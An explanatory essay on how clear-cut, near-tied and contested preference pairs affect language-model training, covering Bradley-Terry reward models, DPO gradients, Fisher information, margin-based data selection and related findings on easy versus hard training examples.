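# Clear-cut, near-tied and contested comparisons: which of them shape a model's values

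## What makes a comparison easy, ambiguous or contested?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. This makes it fluent and well informed but not yet a good assistant, because much of what people write is wrong, rude or irrelevant, and the model has learned from that too. Developers therefore train it further, first by giving it good answers to imitate, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then usually by giving it comparisons.

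A comparison, or preference pair, is a prompt with two answers and a label that marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of chatbot answers. A user asks who the South African president is, and one model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such things change and are worth checking. The label marks GPT-4's answer as better. This format is appealing partly because judging answers is easier than writing them. For example, most people can tell which of two replies they would rather get when grieving, even though few could write the ideal reply to a grieving stranger.

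The label can come from a person or from an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores answers in a person's place. The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities.

In some comparisons, one answer is obviously better. In others, neither answer is noticeably better, or half the judges strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Most datasets record all three kinds the same way, as a winner and a loser, but it is far from clear that they affect the model in the same way.

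### From a label to a change in the model

Most of this training rests on one assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score r(x, y). Then the chance that a judge picks answer y₁ over answer y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sign ≻ means "beats", the bar means "given", and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, a three-point lead gives it 95%, and a five-point lead gives it more than 99%. Only the difference between the scores, called the pair's margin, affects the probability, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. *Training language models to follow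 instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes this difference as the "log odds" that a labeler will prefer one response to the other.

Nobody can observe r, so developers estimate it. They take a language model, swap its final layer for one that outputs a single number, and train the resulting reward model to minimise

L(r) = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

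Here y⁺ is the answer that won, y⁻ is the answer that lost, log is the natural logarithm, and the average is over all comparisons in the dataset. A pair adds about 0.05 to the sum if the reward model scores the winner three points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 3.05 if it scores the loser three points higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the SFT model that the policy started from.

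Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The policy that does best under reward-plus-penalty has an exact formula: it takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by e^(r/β), up to a constant for the prompt. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Turned around, the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy: r equals β times the log of how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so that awkward last term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

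L(π) = − average of log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ).

Here π(y|x) is the policy's probability for answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the reference model's. The expression inside σ is the implicit reward gap, the margin the policy assigns to the pair. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the winning answer and halved that of the losing answer. The gap is then 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and σ converts it to a 53% chance that the winning answer is preferred.

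Neither loss accounts for how *much* better the winner was. Annotators often record this, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the survey, describes the usual practice as discarding it and keeping only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its reward-model loss subtracted a term for the strength of the preference, so the reward model had to score a strongly preferred answer further above the rejected one. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

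### Three kinds of comparison

In a clear-cut (or easy) comparison, one answer is so much better than the other that nearly all judges choose it. For example, the prompt asks for 15% of 80, and the two answers are "12" and "roughly 20".

In a near-tie, or ambiguous comparison, each judge finds the two answers almost equally good, so the label is close to random. For example, a user asks for a name for a grey cat, and the answers are "Ash" and "Smoky".

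A comparison is contested when individual judges have firm preferences that conflict. For example, a woman writes that her dying father keeps asking after his brother, who died last week, and she wants to know what to tell him. One answer advises her to break the news gently, and the other advises her to spare him the news. Many judges will be sure which answer is better, but they won't all choose the same one.

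Real contested pairs can be less serious. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, reproduce two from MultiPref, a preference dataset that keeps individual annotators' choices. In one, the prompt asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer is a flat no, the other calls the question open, and two annotators chose differently. In the other pair, the prompt asks for five blue cocktails. One annotator chose the bare recipes, and another chose the version with a chatty introduction. Xu and co-authors insist on distinguishing such cases from ties. If several annotators all choose "tie", they agree that they have no preference.

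Bradley-Terry can represent the cat names as a margin near zero and the percentage as a large margin, but it can't represent the dying father. As Liu and colleagues point out, the formula assumes that all annotators share the same hidden preferences. If two camps of equal size have margins of +5 and −5 for the truthful answer, their pooled votes split evenly, so the best-fitting score is a tie, although nobody in either camp thinks the two answers are equally good.

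In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general result that minimising the reward-model loss finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the pooled choice probabilities, even if the choices did not come from such a model. In a synthetic test, they disturbed the data so that no set of scores could reproduce it. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores had settled near their target, but the predicted choice probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 on undisturbed data. Real data can break the Bradley-Terry assumption when people split into rival camps, or when preferences form a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains such cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons.

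### What a split vote hides

If 100 judges each see a pair once, have to pick a winner, and split 50 to 50, the pair could be a near-tie or contested. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

In their set-up a judge who looks at a pair may lean one way, lean the other way, or have no preference at all. If the interface offers no third button, a judge with no preference flips a fair coin. Three numbers then describe the pair. The average direction μ runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for an even vote. The persistent disagreement τ is the variance, from judge to judge, of their individual average leanings. And α is the share of responses that are really "no preference". An even vote fixes μ at 0 and leaves the other two almost free:

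| What is going on | τ | α | Forced vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge wavers, and might choose differently tomorrow | 0 | 0 | 50–50 |
| Two equal camps, each certain | 1 | 0 | 50–50 |
| Nobody has a preference, and the interface makes them pick | 0 | 1 | 50–50 |

The middle row is a contested pair and the other two are near-ties. More votes of the same sort can't distinguish them, because all three situations produce exactly the same stream of votes. Lopsided results have the same problem, since a 70–30 vote (μ = 0.4) is compatible with any τ from 0 to 0.84.

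Asking the same judge twice does help. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two different judges disagree, minus the rate at which one judge disagrees with himself, is exactly τ/2. If judges split into two equal camps, each certain of its answer, two random judges disagree half the time and no judge contradicts himself, so the difference is one half and τ is 1. If every judge wavers evenly between the two answers, both rates are one half and τ is 0. Repeated questions still don't distinguish wavering from hidden indifference, so judges also need a "no preference" option. Using both makes all three numbers measurable.

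The proof assumes that a judge's two answers are independent apart from his stable leaning, but a real judge may remember his first answer and repeat it, which would make a wavering judge look like one with a firm preference. The experiments are simulations built to match the theorems. To sort a single pair with 95% confidence when τ and α each lie 0.1 away from the cut-off, the formal guarantee requires more than 15,000 repeated judgments and four times as many ordinary votes. The simulations worked with 512 ordinary votes per pair and at most 64 of each special kind, but that is still far more than the one label that many pairs get. Identifying who is in each camp is even harder than measuring the split. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise choices from a mixed population are not enough to identify the camps, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed.

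*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Visitors declared more ties when the two models were closer overall (the correlation between margin and tie rate was −0.575). Among the closest matches, the median tie rate was 21.1%, so nearly four in five votes still picked a winner. This does not measure how often a single pair of answers is a tie, because two models can be level overall while one clearly wins on any given prompt. Still, it suggests that an even overall score is weak evidence of indifference.

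### Rival measures of difficulty

Researchers who want to sort a dataset into easy and hard pairs seldom have repeated labels, so they use whatever number is available. There are at least five candidates, and they measure different things.

An invented example shows how far a model's ranking can be from an expert's judgment. A user asks how to preserve green beans in jars at home. The first answer is long, friendly and neatly numbered, and recommends boiling the jars for three hours. The second, in two blunt sentences, says that boiling is not enough for beans because botulism spores survive it, and recommends a pressure canner. A food-safety expert would reject the first answer at once, but a small model that has mostly learned to prefer long, tidy answers may well rank it higher. In this example, the label follows the experts, and a margin is positive when it favours the correct answer.

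| Measure | Where the number comes from | The green beans (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | People or an LLM judge rate each answer | Experts give 5 and 1: clear-cut |
| Outside reward model's margin | A separately trained reward model scores both answers | −0.5: looks like a near-tie |
| Implicit reward gap | The model in training, from its own probabilities | −2: the wrong way round |
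| Held-out loss | The DPO loss of a copy that trained on other pairs | 2.13: very difficult |
| Annotator agreement | Several judges label the pair | Experts 5–0, passers-by 3–2 |

So the pair is clear-cut to experts but difficult for this model, which is slow to rank it correctly or ranks it wrongly. Both can be true because a rating gap measures how far apart a judge scores the answers, while a loss measures how much trouble a model has ranking them. In a paper on data selection, "hard" can mean either a small rating gap or a high loss, and a margin is difficult to interpret without knowing who or what gave the scores.

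In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) divided preference pairs into easy, medium and difficult by held-out loss, then compared the groups by the gaps in GPT-4's ratings and the margins of a reward model called ArmoRM. The difficult pairs tended to have longer answers and more negative margins, but the three groups overlapped so heavily that neither measure could replace the loss. The easiest pairs were unsurprising. In one, the rejected answer responded to a plain question about rainwater with giggling, bouncing and baby talk.

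In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) plotted outside margins against implicit ones on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of scored answers, and found only a weak correlation. Some pairs with a large positive implicit gap had a strongly negative outside margin. But the implicit gaps of two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, agreed closely. Reward models also disagree with each other, so this pattern doesn't establish that the outside reward model is objective and the small models merely share a bias. When Deng and colleagues picked the pairs that one strong reward model separated most widely, some were ambiguous when scored by a second reward model with a similar benchmark ranking.

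The outside scorer can also be wrong. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe a pair in which a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher, while the language model's own gap favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Anyone who took this disagreement as a sign that the language model had a lot to learn would have trained it hard to prefer the wrong answer.

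*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested human strength ratings on HelpSteer3, in which annotators grade each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). The paper set one annotator aside, kept the cases where all the others favoured the same answer, and checked whether the held-out annotator agreed. That annotator agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' preference was weak, and always when it was middling or strong. This result supports strength ratings less than it seems to, because requiring the others to be unanimous removes most of the contested pairs before the test begins.

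Even a perfect rating would not separate the size of the difference between two answers from the noise in people's choices. Khorasani and colleagues let this noise, q(x), vary by prompt, so the chance of preferring y₁ is σ( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / q(x) ). A margin of 2 with noise 1 then gives the same choice probabilities as a margin of 4 with noise 2. Strong agreement can mean that one answer is much better, or just that the prompt was clear enough for everyone to notice a small difference.

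### Three senses of "shaping"

How much a comparison shaped a model also depends on how its influence is measured. Researchers use three measures, and the same comparison can score high on one and near zero on another.

The most literal measure of how much training shapes a model is how far the parameters move. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models before and after each stage of training. The reinforcement-learning stage, which in this paper includes DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of parameters unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. But parameter movement is a poor guide to what a model has learned, so these figures don't show that comparisons matter less than demonstrations. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared a normal DPO run with one in which winner and loser were swapped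 in half of the pairs, leaving no net preference to learn. The two updates were the same size and had nearly the same shape. The runs did share their unswapped half, and the preference learning was not very strong to begin with. Still, a measure that barely changes when the preference is removed cannot show which preferences shaped the model.

Most studies of data selection look at benchmark scores instead. A common one is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Benchmark scores are closer to what developers care about, but whether a model appears to improve depends on the judge and the benchmark. In tests by Gao and colleagues, for example, ordinary DPO raised a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model's score from 43 to 53 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, but lowered its score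 from 41 to 30 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The remaining measure is how much the model's expressed values change, for example its stance on immigration or on lying to a dying person. This change depends on a pair's value gap, meaning how far the preferred and rejected answers differ in stance, and may not depend on the pair's quality margin. *Value Drifts* (2025) estimated stances in UltraFeedback and in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and found only minor differences in stance between most preferred and rejected answers, which differed mainly in features like verbosity and tone.

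The green-bean pair is like that, because both answers assume the beans should be safe to eat and differ only on how to make them safe. The pair about the dying father has a wide value gap but, on a pooled vote, no quality margin. A developer could train a model on thousands of pairs like the green-bean one and raise its benchmark scores, while its advice to the daughter stayed the same as it was after SFT.

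## How much can a single comparison teach, in theory?

In training, every comparison pushes the model's parameters some distance in some direction, and a little calculus gives both. Write d for the model's current gap in favour of the labelled winner, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). The pair's loss is then −log σ(d). Since the derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), which equals σ(−d), the chain rule gives

∇ℓ = − σ(−d) · ∇d.

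The gradient ∇d is the list of derivatives of the gap d with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction that widens the gap fastest, and training moves the parameters that way with weight σ(−d). That weight is the probability the model gives to the rejected answer, which is the wrong answer if the label is right.

| Model's gap in favour of the labelled winner | Model's probability for the winner | Weight of the push |
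|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

DPO uses the same weight, multiplied by β, with the implicit reward gap as d. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

The pairs that push hardest are the ones where the model disagrees with the label. The green-bean pair, with its gap of −2, pushes nearly 19 times as hard as a pair the model already ranks correctly by three points. A developer wants this when the label is right, but the weight depends only on how far the model and the label disagree, and either could be wrong. Suppose the model favours "12" over "roughly 20" as 15% of 80 by three points, and an annotator who means to choose "12" clicks on "roughly 20" by mistake. The weight jumps from 0.05 to 0.95, and the push goes the wrong way. It takes about twenty correct labels on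 the same pair to offset that mistake.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, call the average damage from such slips gradient bias, the difference between the gradients on noisy and clean labels. A flipped label removes a correct update with weight σ(−d) and adds a wrong one with weight σ(d). These weights always add up to 1, so the damage depends on how likely a flip is and how sensitive the gap d is to the parameters. Their method gives less weight to parts of an answer where both are high.

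*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that under DPO and four of its variants, the influence of a flipped label never fades to zero, however low the probability the model gives it. The paper's alternative multiplies the influence by a power of σ(d), so that it does fade, but a correct label on a pair the model gets badly wrong, like the green beans, then loses influence too. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and reverses comparisons that look mislabelled. However, reversing every label in the dataset, along with every verdict on which labels are reliable, would give an equally good fit. The method favours the original labels over their opposites only because it includes a penalty for each reversal.

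A strong push is also not the same as a lasting lesson. If y⁺ would beat y⁻ in a share s of all votes, the average weight over many labels on that pair is

s · σ(−d) − (1 − s) · σ(d) = s − σ(d),

so the pushes balance once the model's probability matches the vote share. With the two names for a grey cat, a model that starts at a gap of zero gets a push of weight 0.5 from every label, and with enough labels the pushes cancel out.

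### What a label reveals about the judges

Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate what judges want from their labels. It is easiest to compute in a linear reward model, where the reward is θ · φ(x, y). Here φ is a list of numbers describing the answer, and θ holds one weight for each number. Real reward models have this form in their last layer. Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that φ can be the language model's internal summary of the text, which is 4,096 numbers long in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA.

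Let Δ be the difference between the two answers' features, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), and let p = σ(θ · Δ) be the chance that y₁ wins. If y₁ does win, the log-probability of the label has gradient (1 − p)Δ. If it loses, the gradient is −pΔ. Fisher information is the average of this gradient multiplied by itself:

I = [ p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² ] ΔΔᵀ = p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ.

The outer product ΔΔᵀ is a grid of the products of all pairs of entries of Δ, including each entry with itself. Information from independent labels adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimated θ.

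A pair is therefore informative if the vote is uncertain, which makes p(1 − p) large, and if the answers differ a lot, which makes Δ large. These two conditions often conflict, since very different answers tend to produce lopsided votes. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares the lopsided case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

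A case with a single parameter shows where the balance lies. Suppose judges care only about brevity, and an answer earns θ points for every hundred words it saves. If one answer is x hundred words shorter than the other, it wins with probability p = σ(θx), and one label carries information x²p(1 − p) about θ. With θ equal to 1:

| x | Shorter answer wins | p(1 − p) | Information | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
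|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 | About 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 | About 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 | About 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 | About 600 |

If the answers are equally long, the vote is a coin toss whatever θ is, so it gives no information about θ. If one is 500 words shorter, it wins 98% of the time when θ is 0.8 and 99.8% when θ is 1.2, and it takes many votes to detect the difference. At 240 words the two rates are 87% and 95%, which are much easier to tell apart. The information from one vote, x²p(1 − p), peaks where the derivative of its logarithm is zero. For θ = 1, this gives x(2p − 1) = 2, so x ≈ 2.4, and the shorter answer wins about 92% of the time. For other values of θ, the best x is 2.4/θ, and the winning rate is the same.

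This contradicts a common rule in active learning, that the most informative pairs are those to which the model gives 50/50 odds. The rule is correct when the feature difference has a fixed size, as when teachers rank essays by comparing two at a time. Each essay has its own unknown score, so Δ is always +1 for one essay and −1 for another, and only p(1 − p) varies. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of ranking. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcome recovered the ranking best at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, a rule designed to spread the estimated scores apart did better.

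The 92% figure applies to the one-parameter case. With several parameters, a pair can have both an even vote and a large Δ. For example, judges might find an accurate but curt answer and a warm answer with a small mistake equally good overall. Their vote is then 50/50, but Δ is large, so the label carries a lot of information about how they trade accuracy against warmth. The vote on "Ash" and "Smoky" is also even, but the two barely differ, so there is little to learn from it.

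Votes can also split evenly because judges miss a difference they would care about. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard because the answers are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, a judge with attention a sees a true margin δ as aδ, and a label carries a²p(1 − p) of information about δ. Halving attention therefore cuts the information to about a quarter when votes are close to even.

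Suppose the safer green-bean answer has a true margin of 4. A food-safety expert with full attention picks it 98% of the time. A hurried passer-by with an attention of 0.05 sees a margin of 0.2 and picks it 55% of the time. By Xing's bound, identifying the better answer with 95% reliability takes at least 82 such passers-by. A selection rule that favors 50/50 votes would still rate this pair among the best to send them.

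### Choosing a whole set of comparisons

A single pair gives information only along the direction of Δ. A thousand pairs that differ only in length measure the preference for brevity very well but give no information about the preference for accuracy. So the best set of comparisons generally combines pairs that complement each other instead of repeating the single best pair.

D-optimal design is a classical way to choose such a set. The uncertainty about θ forms an ellipsoid around the estimate, and a D-optimal set makes the volume of that ellipsoid as small as possible. Since the volume shrinks as the determinant of the information grows, the rule is to choose the set C, within the budget, that maximises

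det( Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ ), summed over the pairs i in C.

Here p̂ᵢ is the current model's estimate of the winning probability. Suppose θ has one weight for accuracy and one for warmth, and each label carries 0.4 units of information about just one of them. Ten labels on accuracy give a determinant of 4 × 0 = 0, because they carry no information about the warmth weight. Nine labels on accuracy and one on warmth give 3.6 × 0.4 = 1.44, and five on each give 2 × 2 = 4.

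The best comparisons for learning θ depend on θ itself, so p̂ has to be an estimate. Statisticians call such designs locally optimal for this reason, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains. Shen and colleagues deal with this by training a reward model, using its probabilities to choose the next batch of comparisons, collecting the labels and training again. They compute the information for the last layer only, treating the features beneath it as known, although training changes those features too. In their tests, this kind of selection did better than most rival rules.

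### The case for wide margins

Fisher information favours moderate margins, at least in the one-parameter case. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for wide ones. Suppose 80 out of 100 judges would choose answer y₁. An ideal loss would count a win for y₁ with weight 0.8 and a win for y₂ with weight 0.2. A dataset with one label per pair counts the recorded winner with weight 1. If that winner is y₁, the two losses differ by (1 − p)d, where p is the share of judges who favour y₁ and d is the reward model's gap. Lin and colleagues write the mean squared error as

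[ Var(p) + (1 − mean of p)² ] × mean of d².

They conclude that the error is smallest when p is high and varies little from pair to pair, which means wide and consistent margins.

The derivation is weak where Lin and colleagues replace the exact error, the average of (1 − p)²d², with a product of averages. p and d rise together, and the replacement treats them as unrelated. If the reward model's gaps are accurate, so that p = σ(d), the exact difference between the losses is d · σ(−d). This difference is zero for a tie, peaks at 0.28 for a margin of about 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at a margin of 3 and 0.03 at 5. The exact formula therefore favours very wide margins over moderate ones, but it gives no reason to discard near-ties, whose error is almost zero.

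A small sampling error in the loss doesn't mean that a pair is informative, either. If the recorded winner varies with the vote, as it does in real data, the variance of one pair's loss is p(1 − p)d². In the brevity example with θ = 1, this equals the Fisher information. A dataset of pairs that no judge could get wrong would therefore have almost no sampling error in its loss, but it would also provide almost no information about θ.

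The experiments are more persuasive than the derivation. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the training pairs by the size of its margins, and retrained on the top-ranked pairs. They then trained policies with the resulting reward models, and GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the dataset's preferred answers. The table gives the policies' win rates and, for the two kinds of subset, shows the best result among several subset sizes.

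| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-margin subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% (top 40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% (top 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% (top 50%) |

Choosing the best subset size from the test results inflates the scores of both wide-margin and random subsets, but the wide-margin subsets also did better at nearly every size. The gains tended to shrink once the filter removed more than about half of the data. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the remaining preferences being too simple. The reason the filter worked is less clear. Reward models trained on the filtered data were about as accurate on held-out labels as those trained on random subsets. Wide-margin pairs probably also had cleaner labels, since GPT-4 gave more consistent verdicts on them when asked about each pair twelve times. The benefit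 may have come partly from removing bad labels, and the theory about margins doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the wide margins themselves.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues also conclude that large margins help, but the margins in their theorem are a different quantity. They ask how often a learned reward model ranks new pairs correctly. A new pair comes out in the right order if the error in its estimated margin is smaller than its true margin. For any threshold k, this leads to a guarantee of the form

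accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C / (k²λ).

C falls as the number of comparisons grows and rises as the reward model becomes more complex. The new quantity, λ, is the connectivity of the training comparisons. If annotators compare answer W with X and Y with Z, but never compare across the two pairs, no amount of such data will show whether W is better than Y, and λ is zero. In a linear model, λ measures how much the training pairs vary in the direction where they vary least, so it serves much the same purpose as the determinant in D-optimal design.

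This guarantee uses the margins between test pairs, so it shows that widely separated answers are easier to rank but doesn't show that they make better training data. Pukdee and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on synthetic data with 16 items. When they spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order, the learned rankings became more accurate, especially with few comparisons. When they kept the scores fixed and changed which answers appeared as losers, an extreme preference for either weak or strong losers lowered connectivity, and low connectivity was reliably associated with poor accuracy.

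They found a similar pattern in real data when they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. The model trained on HH-RLHF had wider margins than the one trained on SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences (10.8 against 8.8), but less than a quarter of the connectivity. It ranked 74% of test pairs correctly, against 78% for the SHP model. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the widest margins and the best accuracy, 82%, but it had the advantage of matching the test prompts. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity from those of other differences between the datasets.

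This trade-off appears in a common way of building comparisons, in which a developer samples N answers to a prompt, picks the best, and pairs it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, when the loser is instead drawn independently, the margins of the learned reward grow in proportion to N. Connectivity can shrink exponentially as N grows, because nearly every comparison includes one of the very best answers and middling answers are rarely compared with each other. In simulations, larger N did better when comparisons were scarce, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 did better than N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 worked as well as 8,192 with N = 2. The smaller N caught up there as data grew but never did better, perhaps because the test depended less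 on comparisons between middling answers.

The effect of those middling answers depends on the task. On a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues got the clearest improvement by sampling more low-scoring answers before picking the best. They attribute this to middling answers filling the space between harmful and acceptable ones, which widens the learned margin between the two.

### Where the assumptions fail

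Most of these results assume that all judges share one reward, that the Bradley-Terry formula has the right form, and that labels are independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar assumptions and warns that real preferences often violate them.

Fitting a model with the wrong functional form can produce a wrong ranking even when every majority is right. In an example by Xing, answer A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. A beats both B and C in only 60% of votes, because its advantages are hard to notice, while B beats C in 88%. The best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, because B gets so much credit for its easy wins over C. In Chatbot Arena votes, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in log odds between models was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce an average of 2.5%. The excess is real but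 small, and it may come from pooling different prompts and voters rather than from limited attention.

Labels are not independent when the same people label many pairs. If ten judges with fixed opinions each label a contested pair ten times, the Fisher formula treats the hundred labels as independent, even though they reflect only ten opinions.

Contested pairs directly violate the assumption of a shared reward. In the example of the woman whose dying father asks after his brother, suppose again that two equal camps have margins of +5 and −5 for telling him the truth. Within either camp, p(1 − p) is about 0.007. Pooling the votes moves p to 0.5 and raises p(1 − p) to 0.25, nearly 38 times as much. Under the formula, the pair is now highly informative about a single reward that nobody holds, and a D-optimal rule that used the pooled probability would tend to select it.

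## Do easy or hard examples teach more outside preference data?

Researchers were comparing easy and hard training examples well before they had preference data. They first studied text and image classifiers, and more recently models that learn to solve maths problems. Nearly all of these examples have a correct answer, so researchers can easily test a selection rule by training one model on the selected examples and another on a random set of the same size, then counting each model's mistakes.

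### Mapping a dataset

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) sorted examples by how a model behaved while learning them. They trained the language model RoBERTa-large and, after each pass through the data, recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct label. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation.

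| Probability of the correct label over four passes (invented) | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.29 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Hard to learn |

"Ambiguous" here means that the model's prediction wavers during training, not that people find the answer unclear.

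One of the datasets was WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models, each on a third of the dataset, and tested them on other WinoGrande sentences and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a similar test created separately.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
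| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Easiest third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

The results for the ambiguous and hard-to-learn thirds were too close to separate, given the variation between runs, but both clearly beat the easy third. Easy examples still mattered. When the training set shrank to the most ambiguous 17% of the data, the model did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of that set with easy examples fixed this, and on WinoGrande the model then beat one trained on a random 17% of the data.

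Some hard-to-learn examples were mislabelled. In one, Jason got into a financial hole, unlike Joel, because one of them managed his fortune poorly, and the labelled answer is Joel. Swayamdipta and colleagues built a classifier that flagged likely errors from low confidence alone, and two of them relabelled 100 examples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. The classifier flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 examples but about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000. WinoGrande's creators had checked its labels carefully, which probably helps explain why its hard examples were such good training data.

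### Plentiful and scarce data

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that whether easy or hard examples teach more depends on how much data there is to choose from. Their theory uses perceptrons, simple classifiers that draw a flat boundary through the space of inputs. A "teacher" perceptron with weights T labels each random input x with y, the sign of T · x. A "probe" student trains briefly on these labels and ends up with weights J. The margin of an example is y(J · x), so an example far on the correct side of the probe's boundary has a large margin and counts as easy. A new student then trains on only the hardest or only the easiest examples until it has fully learned them.

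With little data, the student has to find the rough direction of T. A hard input lies almost at right angles to T, so it reveals little about that direction, while an easy input points roughly along T or opposite to it. Suppose inputs have 200 dimensions, the margins are exact, and a crude student averages the inputs after flipping the sign of those labelled −1. Given a pool of 250 examples, it misclassifies about 27% of new inputs if it learns from the easiest 50, 38% if it learns from a random 50, and 48% if it learns from the hardest 50.

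With plenty of data, the student soon learns the rough direction and classifies nearly all easy inputs correctly, so more of them would change little. Its remaining errors are on inputs near the boundary, and hard examples become the better choice.

With random examples, halving the student's error takes twice as much data. Sorscher and colleagues show that the error can fall exponentially if the developer discards a larger share of the data as the pool grows. But this requires an accurate measure of difficulty. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

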